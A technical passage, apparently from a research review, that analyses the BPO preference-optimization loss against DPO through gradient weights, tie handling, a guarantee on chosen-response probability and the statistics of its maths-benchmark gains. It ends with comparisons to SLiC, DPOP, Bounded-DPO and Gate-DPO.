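Each pair can be plotted as a point on a plane, with r_w on the horizontal axis and r_l on the vertical axis. Every pair starts at the origin and should move right and down. The two scores are equal along the line r_l = −r_w/α, which passes through the origin and slopes down to the right. BPO updates the chosen response to the left of this switching line and the rejected response to the right of it.

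BPO updates the chosen response if both responses have lost probability (the lower left quadrant) and the rejected response if both have gained probability, whatever the value of α. In the other two quadrants, the choice depends on α.

On this plane, points with the same DPO loss lie on a diagonal along which both log-ratios rise by equal amounts, while BPO's equal-loss points form a right angle with its corner on the switching line. Moving only right or only down from that corner does not reduce the BPO loss, so both responses have to improve for it to fall.

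Suppose a single pair's two gradients are equally long and orthogonal, so each update changes one log-ratio and leaves the other unchanged. Let β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, and let each update change a log-ratio by 200 times the weight, which is large enough to keep the example short.

| Update | Response | Weight | r_w | r_l | −α r_l | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
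| 1 | Rejected | −0.025 | 0 | −5 | 2.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | Chosen | +0.050 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | 0.58 |
| 3 | Rejected | −0.022 | 10 | −9.4 | 4.7 | 0.49 |
| 4 | Rejected | −0.019 | 10 | −13.2 | 6.6 | 0.42 |
| 5 | Rejected | −0.017 | 10 | −16.6 | 8.3 | 0.36 |
| 6 | Rejected | −0.015 | 10 | −19.7 | 9.8 | 0.32 |
| 7 | Rejected | −0.014 | 10 | −22.4 | 11.2 | 0.31 |
| 8 | Chosen | +0.027 | 15.4 | −22.4 | 11.2 | 0.28 |

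The first update does not reduce the loss, because the chosen response's score, r_w, is still zero. The second update takes r_w to 10, and BPO then needs five updates to bring the rejected response's score past 10. After the eighth update, the rejected response is behind again. The pair of scores moves down the plane in steps on either side of the switching line, but this does not show whether training is slower.

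### The larger of two losses

BPO has a simpler description that does not mention a minimum of log-ratios. The function −log σ decreases as its input grows, so the lower score always has the higher loss:

L = max(−log σ(β r_w), −log σ(−αβ r_l))

Each term is a logistic loss for one response. The first is small when the policy makes the chosen response much more probable than the reference model does, and the second is small when the policy makes the rejected response much less probable than the reference model does. At each step, BPO updates the policy using only the larger term. DPO applies a single logistic loss to the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so it has no separate terms to compare.

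A third possibility is to add the two terms. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) does this with α = 1, training the policy as a classifier that labels chosen responses as good and rejected ones as bad. The paper proves that the sum always exceeds the DPO loss. The BPO loss at α = 1 is the larger of the two terms, so it is at least half their sum, and twice the BPO loss therefore also exceeds the DPO loss. Driving the BPO loss to zero thus drives the DPO loss to zero as well. The converse fails, as the pair at −30 and −50 shows.

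The theorem still holds if one subtracts the same constant from both rewards. The constant cancels in the DPO loss but not in the sum, which comes closest to the DPO loss when the constant is halfway between the two rewards. Suppose BPO used α = 1 and measured each pair from that midpoint instead of from zero. Both scores would then equal half the margin, so neither response would lag, and the loss would be −log σ(βm/2), which is DPO with β halved. Taking the minimum would therefore have no effect. BPO differs from DPO because it measures each response from a fixed zero, the probability that the reference model gives it.

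### What the gap adaptor does

Sun and colleagues found that accuracy rises and then falls as α increases, peaking at α = 0.5 with the logistic loss and α = 0.3 with a hinge loss. They conclude that moderately relaxing the constraint on rejected responses helps. This is true of the size of an individual update, but a smaller α also moves the switching line, which has nearly the opposite effect.

On the line, the two sigmoid factors are equal, so the rejected response's weight is α times the chosen response's. At the start of training with β = 0.1, an update to the rejected response has a weight of −0.05 at α = 1 and −0.015 at α = 0.3. (A smaller α does not reduce the weight everywhere. Because α is also inside the sigmoid, the weight fades more slowly as r_l falls, and below about −22 the weight at α = 0.3 is the larger of the two.)

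On the line, −r_l equals r_w/α, so α determines how far the rejected log-ratio must fall, for a given r_w, before BPO returns to the chosen response. When r_w has reached 10, r_l must fall to −10 at α = 1 but to about −33 at α = 0.3.

Both effects increase the number of updates that go to the rejected response. With equally long and orthogonal gradients, such an update moves r_l by α times as much as an update to the chosen response would move r_w, and only a fraction α of that movement counts towards the score. It takes about 1/α² updates to the rejected response to match one update to the chosen response, which is 4 at α = 0.5 and 11 at α = 0.3. (The example above needed five because the early update to the chosen response was unusually large.)

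The last column of this table extends the example to the equivalent of a hundred updates, using many tiny updates that add up to the same total.

| α | First weight on rejected | r_l on the line when r_w = 10 | Rejected updates per chosen update | Final r_w and r_l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | −10 | 1 | 46 and −46 |
| 0.5 | −0.025 | −20 | 4 | 36 and −72 |
| 0.3 | −0.015 | −33 | 11 | 27 and −90 |

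At the end of training, the smallest α gives the least probable rejected response and the smallest gain for the chosen one. Early in training, however, a smaller α lowers the rejected response less. After the equivalent of one update, r_l is about −2.7 at α = 0.3 and −4.4 at α = 1. A smaller α always shifts the balance towards lowering the rejected response rather than raising the chosen one.

The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − βb), so its updates keep a constant size until the balanced margin b reaches 1/β and then stop. At β = 0.1, updates on a pair stop when r_w is at least 10 and r_l is at most −10/α. If training gets that far, lowering α from 1 to 0.3, the value that worked best for Sun and colleagues, tightens the limit on r_l from −10 to about −33.

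At the other extreme, α = 0 fixes the rejected response's score at zero. The balanced margin can never exceed zero, and BPO only restores chosen responses that have fallen below their starting probability. Poor accuracy at a very small α could therefore come from limiting increases in the chosen response's probability, as well as from penalizing the rejected response too little.

I would not read the accuracy results as support for leniency, but they do not refute it either. Changing α at a fixed learning rate simultaneously changes the size of the updates, the balance between the responses and the speed of saturation. The log-ratio curves in the appendix of Sun and colleagues use α = 1, so they cannot show which of these changes helped at α = 0.5. Publishing the same curves for each α would do much to settle the question.

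### Ties and the first update

Every pair starts on the switching line because both log-ratios start at zero. Sun and colleagues' gradient formula assigns ties to the rejected response. If the formula is read literally, the first update lowers the probability of the rejected responses in the first batch and gives the chosen ones no weight.

Software may do something else at a tie, because a minimum has no unique derivative there. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, explains for the equivalent case of a maximum that any weighted average of the tied gradients is valid. Libraries that compute gradients automatically have to pick one. PyTorch takes the shortest valid gradient for each operation, according to *Autograd mechanics*, so two numbers that tie for the minimum each get half the gradient. A developer confirms this in the forum thread *Gradient of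 `maximum` and `minimum` functions*. JAX, a Google library, splits ties the same way, according to the copy of its source code that Objax publishes.

Small differences in the code can change which response is updated. According to PyTorch's *torch.min* documentation, when entries tie for the minimum along one dimension of an array, the whole gradient goes to the first of them. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, three ways of writing the same loss give three different first updates.

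| Implementation | Weight on chosen | Weight on rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Formula of Sun and colleagues | 0 | −0.025 |
| Minimum of two separate values | +0.025 | −0.0125 |
| Minimum along a dimension, chosen score first | +0.05 | 0 |

At α = 1, the even split gives weights of +0.025 and −0.025, so the first BPO update is a DPO update at half the size.

The forum thread justifies the even split by saying it guarantees a direction that improves the result. The guarantee holds if the two numbers inside the minimum can change independently, but not if both depend on the same network parameters. For example, suppose the squared gradient length is 1 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, with an inner product of 1.5 and α = 1. The even split then lowers r_w by 0.25 units, which increases the BPO loss. Giving all the weight to either response also increases the loss. Both scores improve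 only if the chosen response gets between 60% and 86% of the weight.

Exact ties should matter little after the first update, since updates on other pairs will usually have broken a pair's tie before training reaches it. Low precision could make ties more common. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, values near −247 are a whole unit apart, so log-ratios calculated from log-probabilities stored in that format would often tie. Boustany found that how ties were handled affected the training of image classifiers more at 16 bits than at higher precision.

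### Batches

Training code averages the loss over a batch of pairs, and each pair has its own position on the plane. One batch therefore usually contains updates to some chosen responses and some rejected ones. If W is the set of pairs to the left of the switching line, R the set to the right and N the batch size, the gradient is:

∇L = (1/N) [−Σ_W β σ(−β r_w) ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) + Σ_R αβ σ(αβ r_l) ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)]

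The same training step raises the probability of the chosen response for some pairs and lowers that of the rejected response for others, rather than the whole model alternating between the two. An update for one pair can also move another pair across the threshold.

Sun and colleagues describe BPO as a one-line change to existing DPO code. In the DPO listing in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the relevant line multiplies the margin by β. The BPO version would be:

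`logits = beta * torch.minimum(chosen_logratio, -alpha * rejected_logratio)`

The code has to take the minimum for each pair before averaging over the batch. If it averaged the log-ratios first, all the pairs would switch together, which is a different objective. The listing already computes β times each log-ratio, but only for monitoring and with gradient tracking turned off, so a loss built from those values would not train the model.

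Standard monitoring does not show which responses BPO is updating. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of a widely used open-source training library, does not list BPO among its built-in losses. It records the average rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose the chosen and rejected log-ratios are 20 and 0 in one pair and 0 and −20 in another. Their averages are 10 and −10, which is on the switching line at α = 1, although BPO is updating the rejected response in the first pair and the chosen response in the second. Counting the pairs on each side of the line would show how many updates go to chosen responses and how many to rejected ones.

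## Effects of switching on the chosen response and on accuracy

Sun and colleagues claim that BPO stops chosen responses from losing probability and makes models better at mathematics. They support the first claim with a theorem and log-ratios recorded during training, and the second with benchmark scores. Mathematics is a sensible place to look for a benefit. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that few responses to a maths problem are correct. Probability that leaves a correct solution may well end up on a wrong one for that reason.

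### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns the balanced margin b, multiplied by β. If βb is at least γ for a pair, then:

π_θ(y_w | x) ≥ e^(γ/β) π_ref(y_w | x)

This follows from the definition of the balanced margin, which is the smaller of two scores, one of which is r_w. So r_w is at least γ/β, and taking exponentials gives the result. By the same reasoning, the rejected response's probability is at most e^(−γ/(αβ)) times its reference value.

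How much this protects the chosen response depends on γ. With β = 0.1, a γ of 1 means that the policy makes the chosen response at least 22,000 times as probable as the reference model does. A γ of 0 means that the response is no less probable than under the reference model. If γ is −1, the response may have become 22,000 times less probable, and the theorem still holds. The theorem therefore protects the chosen response only on pairs where training reaches a γ of zero or more, and it does not show that training does so.

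DPO has no equivalent bound, because its margin can grow while both responses lose probability.

*Rethinking DPO* proves a similar lower bound for a different objective, Bounded-DPO, by assuming that every training step reduces the loss. The same assumption would be enough to prove a bound for BPO, because if the loss on a pair never rose above its starting value of 0.69, the pair's balanced margin would never fall below zero. But an update on one pair can raise the loss on another, so the assumption may not hold for individual pairs in a large dataset.

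A weaker guarantee holds for the dataset as a whole. The logistic loss is convex, so its average over all pairs is at least as large as the loss at the average balanced margin. So if the average training loss is below 0.69, the average balanced margin must be positive, and so must the average r_w. Individual pairs can still have negative balanced margins, but each of these has a loss above 0.69, so if the average loss is 0.3, they make up at most 43% of the data. Under DPO, an average loss below 0.69 implies only that the average margin is positive.

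### Why switching can raise both scores

A local calculation shows how BPO can reduce its loss on a pair for which DPO would lower the chosen response's probability. Take α = 1 and the earlier pair in which the chosen gradient has squared length A = 1, the rejected gradient has squared length B = 9, and their inner product is c = 1.5. In units of the learning rate times the weight, the two possible updates have these effects:

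| Update | Change in r_w | Change in −r_l | Change in r_w's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| Rejected response | −1.5 | +9 | −10.5 |

Each update improves one score and worsens the other. An update to the rejected response puts the chosen response 10.5 units further behind, and each update to the chosen response recovers 2.5 units. Near the switching line, BPO therefore makes about 4.2 updates to the chosen response for every update to the rejected one. Over these 5.2 updates, r_w gains 4.2 and loses 1.5, while −r_l gains 9 and loses 6.3. Both scores rise by 2.7 units, or 0.52 per update.

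For any A, B and positive c, the same argument gives:

share of updates to the chosen response = (B + c) / (A + B + 2c)

average rise in r_w and in −r_l per update = (AB − c²) / (A + B + 2c)

In the example, the chosen response gets about 81% of the updates. On the same pair, DPO changes r_w by A − c = −0.5. BPO raises r_w unless the two gradients are parallel, because c² is smaller than AB in every other case.

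No fixed split of the weight would work for every pair. On this pair, a share of 60% to 86% improves both scores. BPO reaches 81% without measuring any gradients, because it returns to the chosen response whenever r_w falls behind.

The gain is smaller when the gradients are more closely aligned. The next table varies the angle between them, with A = 1 and B = 9 held fixed.

| Cosine between gradients | Share of BPO updates to chosen | Change in r_w per BPO update | Change in r_w per DPO update |
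|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | +0.90 | +1.00 |
| 0.5 | 81% | +0.52 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 76% | +0.11 | −1.70 |
| 0.99 | 75% | +0.01 | −1.97 |

When the gradients are almost parallel, raising the likelihood of one response also raises the other's, and BPO's alternating updates nearly cancel. BPO avoids the damage DPO does on such pairs, but the policy learns very little from them. Even at a cosine of 0.5 between the gradients, the margin grows by only 1.04 per BPO update, compared with 7 per DPO update.

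Changing α, the constant that scales the rejected log-ratio, changes the size of the effects but not their direction. At α = 0.3, the chosen response in the example gets 46% of the updates, and r_w rises by 0.22 per update, in units of the chosen response's weight.

### What other pairs can undo

The calculation covers a single pair, treats both gradients as fixed, and assumes small steps and a positive c. A negative c makes the problem easier because every update improves both scores.

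Treating the pair in isolation is the least realistic of these assumptions. Suppose that, for each BPO update on the example pair, updates on other pairs lower its r_w by 0.7 and don't change its r_l. BPO then gives 86% of the pair's updates to the chosen response, but both scores still fall by about 0.05 per update. As r_w drops below zero, the logistic loss puts more weight on the chosen response, but never more than twice the starting weight. If updates on other pairs lower r_w enough, the chosen response keeps losing probability.

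Such conflicts can arise in ordinary data. In the tweets that Yuan and colleagues used, the same answer was chosen for some prompts and rejected for others. If a network barely distinguished the tweets, training would push the probability of the same words both up and down, and choosing which response to update could not resolve the conflict.

### Log-ratios during training

Sun and colleagues tracked r_w and r_l during training with several loss functions, using α = 1 for BPO. r_w declined throughout training with every loss function they used when the margin was the ordinary one, but it stayed positive and kept rising with the balanced margin.

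These curves are the best evidence that BPO prevents likelihood displacement in practice, at least on average. They are also roughly what we should expect if BPO training works at all, since for a convex loss the average r_w on the training data must be positive once the average loss falls below its starting value. The curves therefore mainly show that the optimiser reduced the loss despite any conflicts between pairs.

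The chosen response can lose probability on many pairs without this showing in the average. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) therefore plots the distribution of r_w over all 92,900 chosen responses in the TL;DR training set, for a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model. After one epoch of DPO, a significant portion of these responses had already lost a great deal of probability. The same plot for BPO would show how many pairs still have r_w below zero, and a plot on held-out pairs would show whether BPO also protects chosen responses outside the training data.

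### Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks

For the accuracy experiments, Sun and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of about 57,000 maths problems. They paired the highest-reward response to each problem with the lowest-reward one, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these pairs. They tested the models on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which come from American mathematics competitions, and on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

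On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy over the five benchmarks was 41.0% for DPO and 46.7% for BPO. The abstract gives 35.0% for DPO on this model, which conflicts with the paper's comparison of loss functions. For Llama, the abstract reports an increase from 18.8% to 28.9%.

The 5.7-point difference on Qwen combines the effects of the balanced margin and a change in loss function. The 46.7% figure matches BPO with a hinge loss, which stops updating a pair once its margin is large enough, while DPO uses the logistic loss. An ablation separates the two effects by training with each of six loss functions, once with the ordinary margin and once with the balanced one.

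| Loss function | Ordinary margin | Balanced margin | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 41.0% | 44.5% | 3.5 |
| Hinge | 41.7% | 46.7% | 5.0 |
| Squared | 43.1% | 43.9% | 0.8 |
| Exponential | 43.5% | 43.9% | 0.4 |
| Truncated quadratic | 42.4% | 44.3% | 1.9 |
| Savage | 42.7% | 43.7% | 1.0 |

The like-for-like gain is 3.5 points with DPO's own loss and 5.0 points with the hinge loss. All six gains are positive, which is encouraging, but four are below two points and the average is 2.1. The comparisons are also not independent, since they use the same base model and test problems. Changing only the loss function can matter about as much as changing the margin. With the ordinary margin, the exponential loss scores 2.5 points higher than the logistic loss.

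The 46.7% may also come from the best of the several values of α that Sun and colleagues tried. If they picked that value using the test benchmarks, the figure overstates the accuracy a user should expect from a value chosen in advance. Tuning α also gives BPO an advantage over DPO unless DPO's β and learning rate were tuned to a similar extent. In experiments by Qu and colleagues, changing β alone more than doubled DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

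### How much depends on AIME

Most of the 5.7-point gain in average accuracy comes from AIME 2024, where accuracy rises from 6.7% under DPO to 30.0% under BPO. The benchmark has 30 problems, so the number solved rises from two to nine. The average weights all five benchmarks equally, so these seven problems contribute 4.7 points. The average gain on the other four benchmarks is about 1.3 points.

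The difference is smaller when each problem, rather than each benchmark, is weighted equally. MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench contain 500, 272 and 675 problems, according to *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025). With 30 problems from AIME and 40 from AMC, the total is 1,517. The scores imply that DPO solved 709 of these and BPO 742, a gain of 2.2 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 1.8 points if we treat the two models' results as independent. A paired test would be more sensitive, but requires knowing which problems each model solved.

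If the two models were equally good at AIME problems, a gap as large as two against nine would arise by chance about 4% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. That would be moderately strong evidence of a difference if AIME had been the only benchmark, but it is weaker because AIME had the most striking result of the five benchmarks.

Repeated runs of the same model can also give very different scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The variation was especially large on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and they recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks this small. Sun and colleagues report average accuracies without error bars. They answer "yes" to a question about error bars in their paper's checklist, but their only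 justification is that the paper provides experimental results. Both of their AIME scores correspond to whole numbers of problems, which is consistent with a single run.

Two solved problems is also a very low score for a model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured an average of 20.7% on AIME 2024 for the base model, or about six problems, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points over ten seeds. The evaluation settings may differ, but probably either DPO damaged this model or the model scored low by chance. BPO's gain over the base model would be about three problems.

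### Was the DPO baseline weak?

DPO's average of 41.0% is also below the 44.4% that Sun and colleagues list for supervised fine-tuning. Likelihood displacement, the problem that BPO solves, could explain the low score, but a poorly tuned DPO baseline could explain it equally well.

Results from another group, RLHFlow, suggest that DPO can do much better with the same base model. RLHFlow openly released its *Online-DPO-R1* models and reported scores on the same five benchmarks. Its figures for supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct match those in the BPO paper exactly, which suggests that Sun and colleagues copied them. The BPO paper leaves out the two DPO models from the same release.

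| Model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| No further training (RLHFlow) | 16.7% | 30.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (RLHFlow) | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Fine-tuning on best responses only (RLHFlow) | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Iterative DPO from the base model (RLHFlow) | 26.7% | 47.0% |
| Iterative DPO after fine-tuning (RLHFlow) | 30.0% | 51.8% |
| DPO (Sun and colleagues) | 6.7% | 41.0% |
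| BPO with hinge loss (Sun and colleagues) | 30.0% | 46.7% |

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained the RLHFlow models by sampling several responses to each problem, scoring them with a fixed rule instead of a reward model, and pairing the best with the worst. They formed pairs the same way as in the BPO experiments, but generated new responses from the latest policy after each round. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, also used several rounds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reached an average of 48.2% on five benchmarks with about 8,000 training problems.

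These comparisons show that DPO's own loss can produce a model at least as accurate as the best BPO model. This does not mean BPO is worse than DPO, because generating fresh responses is a substantial advantage, and Sun and colleagues describe their method as limited to fixed datasets. BPO might also help iterative training.

Switching can shift many updates towards chosen responses, so some of BPO's benefit might come simply from training more on correct solutions. In one of their methods, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on the best responses alone and reached 44.4%, almost the same as BPO's 44.5% with the logistic loss. This is only weak evidence, because the training data and the number of rounds differed. Fine-tuning on the chosen half of Sun and colleagues' own pairs would test the idea directly.

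In one example from the BPO paper, the DPO and BPO models were asked for the roots of an equation. The DPO model wrote several unfinished sentences, made algebraic errors and found only one root, 5. The BPO model correctly gave 3, 5 and 7. One selected example is little evidence of overall accuracy, but unfinished sentences are more typical of a model damaged by training than of one that only makes mistakes in algebra.

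### Replications and related comparisons

As of December 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of BPO and no conference or journal version of the June 2025 preprint. Sun and colleagues say their code is available, so replication should be feasible. The closest evidence comes from tests of related methods.

In the largest of these, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 other preference objectives, using five seeds for each. The 19 did not include BPO. On GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 school maths problems, none of them was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons.

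Two methods that also use absolute log-ratios had higher averages than DPO. DPOP, which adds a penalty when the chosen response falls below its reference probability, scored 3.9 points higher, and Cal-DPO, which pulls the log-ratios towards target values, scored 2.4 points higher. Replacing the logistic loss with a hinge loss added only 0.1 points, consistent with the small difference of 0.7 points that Sun and colleagues found with the ordinary margin. The hinge loss alone is therefore unlikely to explain BPO's best score.

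Li concludes that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO, but the experiment was too small to rule out gains like those reported for BPO. Standard deviations between seeds were typically around two points. With five runs per method and a strict significance threshold, an objective had to beat DPO by about five or six points to count as better, whereas Li says the design could detect a difference of one point. The rankings also changed with model size. DPO scored below supervised fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters and above it at 7 billion, so results from the small model may not apply to the 7-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained.

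Other experiments suggest that preventing displacement is not enough to improve a model. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), two common remedies for displacement, Cal-DPO and DPO with an added fine-tuning term for the chosen responses, each scored about half as high as ordinary DPO on both measures of alignment performance. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports a loss of capability on some tasks when a length-normalised version of DPO was combined with supervised fine-tuning.

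A method can protect the chosen response by limiting how much the policy learns from a pair, as BPO does when the two gradients are almost parallel. Whether this improves accuracy depends on what the policy would otherwise have learned. Lambert writes that the practical effect of displacement is not well known and that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the initial model and the data. The initial model made a difference in Tu and colleagues' experiments, where one round of DPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four maths benchmarks from 56.7% to as much as 64.0%, but the same procedure raised Llama-3.1-8B's average only from 25.4% to at most 26.5%.

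## Other objectives that weight the two responses unequally

BPO gives a pair's entire weight to one response at a time. Other objectives also weight the two responses unequally, usually to stop the chosen response from losing probability, but few put all the weight on one response. Their papers describe the changes from DPO as penalties, mixtures, gates or adaptive coefficients, which makes the methods hard to compare. Deriving the gradient weights that each method gives the two responses allows a direct comparison.

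The running example is a pair early in training with r_w = 1 and r_l = −5. At β = 0.1, DPO gives the chosen response a weight of +0.035 and the rejected response a weight of −0.035.

### Hard thresholds

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) has a cut-off for the whole pair. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained models on human preferences with this loss:

L = max(0, δ − log π_θ(y_w | x) + log π_θ(y_l | x)) − λ log π_θ(y* | x)

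The first part of SLiC's loss is a hinge. Until the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by δ, the chosen response has weight +1 and the rejected one −1. Beyond that margin, both weights are zero. The hinge therefore determines which pairs contribute to this part of the loss, but the two weights in a pair are always equal in size. The second part is ordinary fine-tuning on a target text y*, such as a human-written summary. It has weight λ and continues even when the hinge loss is zero.

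The loss has no reference model, so the initial gap between the two log-probabilities counts towards the chosen response's lead. Zhao and colleagues set the required lead δ to 1, which is small for whole responses, since a single extra token can lower a log-probability by more than 1. A pair may therefore contribute no gradient from the first step if its chosen response is much shorter, or keep contributing for a long time if its chosen response is much longer.

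This might have contributed to a problem in their experiments on TL;DR, the dataset of Reddit summaries. When they trained directly on the human-labelled pairs, the model's summaries kept getting longer without stabilizing, although the hinge loss fell as expected. They suspect that text from other models in the data caused this. But if the pairs with longer chosen summaries keep a nonzero gradient longest, they would also push the length up.

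SLiC still worked well. According to a ranking model, summaries from the fine-tuned starting model beat human-written ones 45% of the time. SLiC raised this to 83% with human-labelled pairs and 86% with pairs of the model's own summaries. Further fine-tuning on the best of those summaries reached only 65%, so contrasting good summaries with worse ones helped. However, the pairs behind the 86% figure were chosen using the same ranking model, and the summaries grew from 24 words to about 38. The comparisons also change the whole objective at once, so they do not isolate the effect of the cut-off.

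Later comparisons of SLiC with DPO are mixed. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO matched or beat SLiC at every model size they tried, though the differences were significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. In *Rethinking DPO*, SLiC scored 25.7 and DPO 25.3 on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with checkable instructions.

Other researchers have added a similar fine-tuning term to DPO, with the chosen response as its target. With a coefficient κ on this term, the weight on the chosen log-probability is β σ(−βm) + κ. *Rethinking DPO* points out that the common settings β = 0.1 and κ = 1 make the fine-tuning part at least ten times as large as the DPO part. The fine-tuning part also stays constant throughout training. In the running example, the weights are +1.035 on the chosen response and −0.035 on the rejected one, so the update is mostly supervised fine-tuning.

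DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts its penalty for a falling chosen response inside the sigmoid:

L = −log σ(β[r_w − r_l − λ max(0, −r_w)])

(The method in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) has the same abbreviation but penalises an answer that the reference model generates.)

When r_w is above zero, the loss and both weights are the same as in DPO. When r_w is below zero, the number inside the sigmoid becomes z = β[(1 + λ)r_w − r_l], and the weights are:

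chosen: +(1 + λ)β σ(−z)

rejected: −β σ(−z)

With the usual λ = 5, the chosen weight is six times the rejected one when the penalty is active. The running example stays at ±0.035, but a pair with the same margin and log-ratios of −1 and −7 gets +0.285 and −0.048. The rejected weight also rises because the penalty makes z smaller. DPO-Positive therefore lowers the probability of the rejected response on both sides of the threshold, and only changes how strongly it raises that of the chosen one.

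For the earlier pair with A = 1, B = 9 and c = 1.5, an update above the threshold changes r_w by −0.5 and r_l by −7.5, in units of β σ(−z) times the learning rate. An update below it changes r_w by 6 × 1 − 1.5 = +4.5 and leaves r_l unchanged. So r_w stays near zero, with about one update in ten falling below the threshold, while r_l drops by 6.75 per update on average. BPO raised r_w steadily on this pair but increased the margin much more slowly.

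A small simulation in *Rethinking DPO* shows the same pattern. DPO-Positive prevented the chosen responses from losing probability, but the probability of one of them barely changed while those of the rejected responses fell towards zero. In a longer run with a real language model, however, the chosen responses became more probable. On IFEval, DPO-Positive scored higher than DPO with Qwen2.5-0.5B (26.5 against 25.3) but slightly lower with the 7-billion-parameter version (72.5 against 72.7).

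### Smooth limits on the rejected response

*Rethinking DPO* proposes its own remedy, Bounded-DPO, which limits how much the loss can gain from a falling rejected probability. It replaces the policy's probability of the rejected response with a mixture:

P_mix = λ π_θ(y_l | x) + (1 − λ) π_ref(y_l | x)

Even if the policy's probability falls to zero, the mixture of policy and reference probabilities never drops below 1 − λ times the reference probability. At the recommended λ = 0.5, lowering the rejected response's probability can therefore add at most log 2, or about 0.69, to the margin inside the loss.

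The paper justifies the mixture with the argument from slopes in probability, which does not carry over to parameter updates, but the mixture does change the log-probability weights. By the chain rule, the rejected weight is the chosen weight times −λπ_θ(y_l | x)/P_mix. At λ = 0.5 this factor is simply −σ(r_l), which gives:

chosen: +β σ(−z)

rejected: −β σ(−z) σ(r_l)

Here z is β times the margin calculated with the mixture. At the start of training, the rejected response has half the chosen response's weight. At r_l = −5 it has less than 1% of that weight, so in the running example the chosen response gets +0.046 and the rejected response gets −0.0003. A 200-token response reaches r_l = −5 when each token's probability falls by only 2.5%. Bounded-DPO therefore soon comes close to switching the rejected response off and training on the chosen response alone.

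If r_l rises again, its weight returns. On the pair with A = 1, B = 9 and c = 1.5, r_l settles near −1.6, where the push against the rejected response cancels the rise caused by updates to the chosen one. From then on, r_w grows by 0.75 times the chosen weight per update.

On IFEval, Bounded-DPO scored 27.15 against DPO's 25.25 with Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 74.28 against 72.73 with Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, it scored 29.95% against DPO's 27.45% with the smaller model. These gains are small, given that each comes from a single run. Under IFEval's strictest measure, Bounded-DPO followed the instructions in 14 more prompts than DPO at each model size, which is about one standard error if the two models' results are independent. Each method's score is also the best of several combinations of learning rate and number of epochs. But Bounded-DPO beat DPO at every λ tested, which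 is mildly reassuring.

Gate-DPO reduces the rejected response's weight for a different reason. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, wanted to prevent the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an already improbable response moves probability to the model's favourite. Their loss multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a gate g between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ(β[r_w − g r_l]), with g = σ(50(s − τ))

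In one version, s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities and τ is 0.10. The gate g is almost fully open at s = 0.3, half closed at 0.10 and 92% closed at 0.05. The training code treats g as a constant when it calculates gradients, so the chosen weight is β σ(−β[r_w − g r_l]) and the rejected weight is −g times that. With the gate half closed, the chosen weight in the running example is +0.041 and the rejected weight is −0.021. The chosen weight is larger than in DPO because the gate also shrinks the margin inside the sigmoid, which delays saturation.

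The gate depends on the rejected response's current probability, whereas Bounded-DPO's factor depends on how much that probability has changed. The gate can therefore give a small weight to a rejected response with unusual wording before training has lowered its probability at all.

Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. These are the average changes in log-probability on held-out data:

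| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated text | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 | +14.45 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 | +8.48 |

With the gate, the chosen responses gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The size of the benefit is less certain. In a separate test of different thresholds, which reportedly used the same model and training budget, the log-probabilities of the chosen responses changed by −4.8 under DPO and +3.5 under Gate-DPO. DPO also barely lowered the chosen log-probabilities for LLaMA-7B, one of the two larger models, with a change of only −0.06 on the same dialogues.

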